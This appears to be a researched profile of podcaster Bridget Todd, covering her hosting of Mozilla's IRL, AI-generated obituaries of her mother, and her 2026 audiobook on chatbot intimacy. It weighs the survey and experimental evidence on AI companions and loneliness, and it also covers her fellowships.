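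A privacy policy is strong evidence of what a company allows itself to do, but not of how often the company does it. It is even weaker evidence of dependency, which researchers would have to study in users. In the trailer, Mozilla's *We're Back! IRL Season 8* (2025), Caltrider also considered whether she was worried about people using ChatGPT for sexual roleplay. OpenAI's postponed plan for erotic content later made that question more pressing. Todd returned to the subject of intimacy with chatbots in her 2026 audiobook.

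In the second episode, about brains and memory, Ian Burkhart described an experimental implant that let him move his hand after an accident paralyzed him. Maria Paz Canales, a digital rights advocate, argued against creating a separate set of rights for brain data. The third episode was about cities and included a campaign in Chicago against AI surveillance, which brought armed police into neighborhoods. The fourth covered AI's effects on the planet, including its use in oil drilling and in attempts to decode whale communication.

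Mozilla released a bonus episode, *Watching the Watchers*, on December 18, 2025. Todd had recorded it in front of an audience the month before at the Mozilla Festival in Barcelona, with the activist Simona Levi and the designer Airi Dordas. As of March 2026, it was the newest item in TuneIn's *IRL* listing. There is no sign of a ninth season, though one could have been released since then.

### Who decides the content

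Todd presents *IRL* but doesn't control it as she does her own show. According to the season 7 credits, Mozilla's Insights team "leads the editorial direction", with input from its policy, advocacy, product and marketing teams. Mozilla's Solana Larsen was the editor, and the company Pacific Content led production. In its Shorty Awards entry for *IRL*, Mozilla described "a whole lot of rewriting" on some episodes. It kept changing the episode on self-driving cars until the final minutes because the news in San Francisco was moving so quickly.

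This makes it hard to know which opinions in the scripts are Todd's. In the data work episode, for example, she says she is putting scare quotes around "intelligent". She could have written this first-person line herself or read it from a Mozilla draft. Either way, she was willing to say it, so it probably doesn't contradict her views. A remark in an unscripted discussion on *There Are No Girls on the Internet* is much better evidence of what she thinks.

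Some parts of the scripts are more clearly Todd's own. In the medical episode, she recalled searching online for pictures of a rash on dark skin, finding little of use and almost paying for an expensive bed bug treatment when she actually had poison ivy. Her guest Avery Smith, a software engineer whose wife died of melanoma, found almost no Black skin in a collection of tens of thousands of medical images. Todd's story shows how a shortage of such images can affect someone, though Smith's finding is stronger evidence that the problem is general.

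Mozilla also found guests for season 7 through its own network. Birhane was a Mozilla adviser, and Kathleen Siminyu, who appeared in the language episode, was a fellow on Common Voice, Mozilla's project to collect recordings of speech. Caltrider worked for Mozilla when she appeared in season 6. The show discloses these connections, and the guests know their subjects well. But people who already share Mozilla's aims are less likely to question them. Mozilla also has a commercial interest. According to Science Gallery London's *IRL* page, the foundation owns a company, the Mozilla Corporation. The company's browser, Firefox, competes with Google's Chrome, and *IRL* often criticizes large technology companies.

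### Awards

*IRL* had already won two Webby Awards, which honor work on the internet, before Todd joined. It won several more prizes with her as host:

| Award | Year | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Shorty Impact Award, podcast | 2022 | Silver and Audience Honor |
| Webby Award, technology podcast | 2023 | Winner |
| Anthem Award, responsible technology podcast | Probably 2024 | Silver |
| Shorty Award, science and technology podcast | 2024 | Gold Honor and Audience Honor |
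| Webby Award, best series | 2024 | Honoree |

Mozilla gives the level of the Anthem Award but not the year. Chartable's *IRL* listing shows that Mozilla was still asking listeners to vote for the show on December 14, 2023, so the result probably came in early 2024.

The 2023 Webby is the clearest recognition of Todd's work on *IRL*, though the Webby Awards' entry credits her as host alongside six Mozilla employees and several outside contributors. The audience honors mean less because they depend on public votes, which Mozilla campaigned for. In April 2024, Mozilla asked listeners to vote every day until the end of the month.

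Mozilla also reported that *IRL* had close to 4 million downloads after season 7. That total appears to cover the whole podcast, including the five seasons before Todd, so it doesn't show how many people listened to her seasons.

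## Love at First Prompt, other writing on AI, and fellowships

### AI-written obituaries

In July 2024, between her second and third seasons of *IRL*, Todd told a reporter about an obituary of her mother that her family hadn't written. She is a source for Fast Company's *AI-written obituaries are compounding people's grief*, not its author. Her Berkman Klein Center profile, which dates the article to July 26, could suggest that she wrote it, because its summary reads "Bridget Todd highlights the harms" of such obituaries.

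Her mother, Carolyn Todd, a physician in Richmond, Virginia, had died unexpectedly early that month, while the family was caring for Todd's father after a fall. An obituary from Obitsupdate, a site cluttered with low-quality ads, then spread on social media. Todd said it was full of errors and had nothing specific about her mother, who grew up an orphan in rural Virginia. The family had to deal with the obituary while also making arrangements.

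Chris Silver Smith, a search engine specialist, told Fast Company he thinks the operators of these sites notice a small rise in searches for a dead person's name and quickly publish pages about that person to earn advertising money from the traffic. In his view, paying people to write for so few readers would lose money, but AI makes the pages cheap enough to be worthwhile.

Fast Company called the obituary of Todd's mother only "likely" AI-generated, and its vagueness and errors could also be the work of a careless person. The evidence of AI use is better in the case of Chris Mohney, who wrote a short obituary of his father with his siblings. Within two days he found inflated versions on BNN, a site run from Hong Kong. They credited his father, who had never seen combat, with honors from the Korean War. Mohney could compare these versions with the original, and the New York Times had reported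 that BNN put existing stories through AI tools.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms linked to AI, lists the problem as incident 752, with this article as its only report. The article's account of three bereaved families shows that these pages can hurt people, but not how many people they reach.

### The audiobook and its origin

Simon & Schuster released *Love at First Prompt*, by Todd and Michael Amato, on July 14, 2026. It lasts 5 hours and 55 minutes, and Todd reads it herself. According to the publisher's page, it covers romantic, platonic and therapeutic relationships with chatbots, including some that ended or turned into dependency. Todd and Amato combine her own story with research, expert interviews and recordings of her conversations with people and AI companions. Amato, a producer of her podcast, studies how people use digital tools for their health and has published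 more than 40 peer-reviewed articles.

Todd told 404 Media that the book grew largely out of her own use of ChatGPT while her parents were ill and dying. At first she used it to keep track of medical notes, look up jargon her father's doctors used and find out how to pay for care. Then she began telling it late at night that she was exhausted and worried about him. She never decided to start confiding in it and hardly noticed the change. She was very isolated at the time and barely talking to friends.

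In *Bridget Todd and the Business of AI Intimacy*, she told Varela about a different starting point. She had been reading breathless stories about people attached to chatbots and thinking those people were pathetic or unwell. Both accounts could easily be true, though she hasn't said which came first.

The publisher says that Todd began investigating the subject in 2026, but she had already talked on *IRL* in 2025 about having an AI boyfriend. If work on the book itself began in 2026, she and Amato had little more than six months to report, write and record it. That is enough time for many interviews but not for following how a relationship with a chatbot changes over several years.

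### Todd's argument about companies

Todd argues that people turn to chatbots because they have real needs, and that mocking them explains nothing. Companies own these relationships and can change them whenever they like, so users should ask whether they are willing to depend on them.

Interviews are a good way to learn what needs lead people to AI companions, since users can explain better than anyone why they started. In *Episode 516* of a podcast about the psychology of sex (Lehmiller, 2026), Todd discussed what people want from AI companions, what benefits they report and how constant validation affects them. But people who agree to be recorded may be more comfortable with their choices than those who refuse, and a reported benefit is not necessarily a lasting improvement in someone's life.

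Todd's objection to mocking chatbot users is partly self-criticism. She told Varela that while she was judging them, she wasn't scrutinizing the companies at all. She is right that calling someone pathetic doesn't explain why they talk to a chatbot or why a company built it to keep them talking.

She was surprised not to find much harm to individuals. From the available research, she concluded that most healthy adults are unlikely to suffer "catastrophic harm" from intimacy with AI, but she made exceptions for children and vulnerable adults. She also said there was no large body of research showing that healthy adults were at risk, but a lack of research doesn't show that they are safe. Her conclusion also leaves out ordinary harms, such as seeing friends less often. Healthy adults can become vulnerable for a while, as Todd's experience of bereavement suggests.

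The companies' control is easier to prove. Todd's example is OpenAI's plan for erotic content, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced and then postponed. She compared his handling of it to gaslighting. But users didn't have the feature yet, so nobody lost a companion. A better example is Replika, a companion app whose owner removed erotic role-play in 2023. 404 Media's reading list for the interview includes a Vice report in which users who had grown attached to the app described the change as a sudden sexual rejection.

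The best counterargument is that people can run an AI companion on their own computers with an open model, the kind that guests debated on *IRL*. No company can then alter the companion remotely or read the conversations. This takes some technical skill and a good computer, so Todd's criticism still applies to the apps most people use.

She also worries about what companies do with intimate conversations. A privacy expert in the audiobook advises against telling a chatbot anything you wouldn't tell a gossipy cousin. Todd told Varela that governments hostile to LGBTQ people have pressed dating apps for users' information and could do the same with AI companions, though she said she had not seen this happen.

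Todd asked people in these relationships whether they were comfortable with companies owning and controlling something so intimate. When she recounted the question to 404 Media, she described the companies in it as untrustworthy and indifferent to their users. If she worded it that way in the interviews, the question was leading and the answers would be poor evidence of what users think.

The question also fits awkwardly with her aim of moving attention from users to companies. A user can accept a company's terms or leave, but can't negotiate them, and leaving is hardest for someone who has come to rely on the companion.

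Todd's advice to the companies addresses this better. She told Varela that the companies should slow down, especially while they face lawsuits over self-harm by young users. She also said that people's emotional lives would be the next frontier of digital rights. She didn't propose a specific rule, such as a duty to warn users before changing a companion's personality.

She connected the subject to her podcast's usual concerns by discussing sex work. She said that payment processors refuse to serve sex workers online but did not abandon X in large numbers when Grok was making erotic images. She expects technology companies to take over more erotic work as a result. She also blamed long working hours for leaving people too little time for friendship, and accused technology companies of making loneliness worse and then selling a cure for it.

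### Surveys and evidence on loneliness

Todd's interviews can't show how many people use AI companions or whether the companions make them lonelier. A November 2026 study helps answer the first question. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*).

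About 93% of the young people had at least one strong in-person friendship, which supports Todd's objection to the stereotype of the friendless user. Even if everyone without such a friendship had used an AI companion, about four-fifths of the users would still have had one. But the young people were mostly teenagers and very young adults, and Todd's reassurance about healthy adults doesn't cover children.

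The survey also found that those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. AI may have made them lonelier, perhaps by taking up time they would have spent with other people. Or they may have turned to it because they were already lonely. Something else, such as moving to a new city or losing a parent, could also have caused both. A one-time survey can't separate these explanations. Todd's own story can't either, since she was isolated and confiding in ChatGPT during the same period.

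Among American adults who use the internet, 27% have significant emotional or social involvement with AI, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026). That is close to Gallup's figure for young people, but the surveys measured different things, so they don't show that adults are nearly as likely to have an AI companion.

Both figures can also give an exaggerated impression of how people spend their time with chatbots. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites research on 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, in which only 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection. Many people may confide in a chatbot occasionally but use it mostly for other things. That research leaves out apps designed for companionship.

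To test cause directly, Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Random assignment makes the two groups similar at the start, on average, including in how lonely they are. The people who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others, and the difference remained two weeks after they went back to AI. They also met more people in person and spent more time socializing. Some said they had asked people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI.

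The loneliness results were statistically significant, but not by a wide margin (p = 0.03 after the two weeks and 0.02 at the later check). Participants also knew whether they had given up AI, which could have affected how they described their feelings.

More importantly for Todd's argument, the experiment didn't study AI companions, and about 84% of participants used AI most often for productivity. So it doesn't show that a chatbot boyfriend makes anyone lonelier, but it does support her suspicion that technology companies can worsen the problem they offer to solve. It also suggests that her focus on intimacy may be too narrow, because asking a chatbot for practical help can replace a conversation with a friend even if the user shares nothing personal.

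### Reception and the Harvard discussion

No critic appears to have reviewed *Love at First Prompt*. Coverage has mainly been friendly interviews. 404 Media called it Todd's "most vulnerable work yet", and Varela works for Free Press, an advocacy group that shares many of Todd's concerns about media and technology companies. These interviews explain her views well but are not independent judgments of the book.

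The Harvard discussion with Sherry Turkle on November 19, 2026, may have been more critical. The Berkman Klein Center called it "Crutch or Catalyst? How AI is Changing the Ways We Relate" and also listed the Harvard dean Sean Kelly. The center's notice predates the event, and no account of what the speakers said appears to be public.

Turkle's recent book shows where she and Todd might disagree. According to The Common Reader's *Artificial Intimacy*, an essay that shares the book's title, Turkle considers it a deception whenever a program says "I". She argues that chatbots make people feel heard and even loved, and demand to be treated as if they cared. Her objection would apply just as much to a chatbot run by a charity with perfect privacy. Todd objects mainly to who owns the chatbot and profits from it, so a trustworthy owner would resolve much of her complaint. Someone who agrees with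 Turkle would want companies to stop making chatbots that pose as people, while Todd's argument points first to limits on what chatbot owners can do.

### The Berkman Klein and MacArthur fellowships

Biographies of Todd call her either a fellow or an affiliate of the Berkman Klein Center, and she has been both at different times. The Berkman Klein Center (2024) announced her as a fellow for the 2024–25 academic year, starting on September 1, 2024. Her project was about how misinformation targeting people's identities spreads through podcasts and other audio.

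The center now lists her as an affiliate. It gives no start date, but she presumably changed roles after her fellowship year ended in 2025. Next Chapter Podcasts' *Bridgett Todd*, which misspells her first name, and the website of There Are No Girls On The Internet still use her older title. Her current profile at the center lists no publications from the project.

Readers are more likely to misunderstand her MacArthur title, which refers to the Public Voices Fellowship on Technology in the Public Interest. The OpEd Project, which trains people to contribute to public debate, runs the fellowship with support from the MacArthur Foundation. The foundation lists Todd among 20 people in the program's second group, along with academics, lawyers and a former deputy minister from Croatia.

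According to The OpEd Project's *Public Voices Fellowship on Technology in the Public Interest*, applications for the year-long fellowship closed on September 25, 2025. Fellows attend four training sessions, work with journalist coaches and agree to write at least two opinion pieces. The first session began on October 30, 2025 and the last ended on June 27, 2026, so Todd's year has probably finished. The magazine Convergence lists her as a contributor, with a biography written shortly before the audiobook came out. Her work there may have counted toward the two pieces.

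Todd did not win the MacArthur "genius" award, which is a separate prize. 404 Media called her "a fellow at the MacArthur Foundation", which can easily suggest that she did, because the award's winners are known as MacArthur Fellows. The award was worth $800,000 to each of the 22 recipients in 2025, according to PBS's *22 artists, scientists and authors selected for $800,000 MacArthur ‘genius grants’*, and people can't apply for it.
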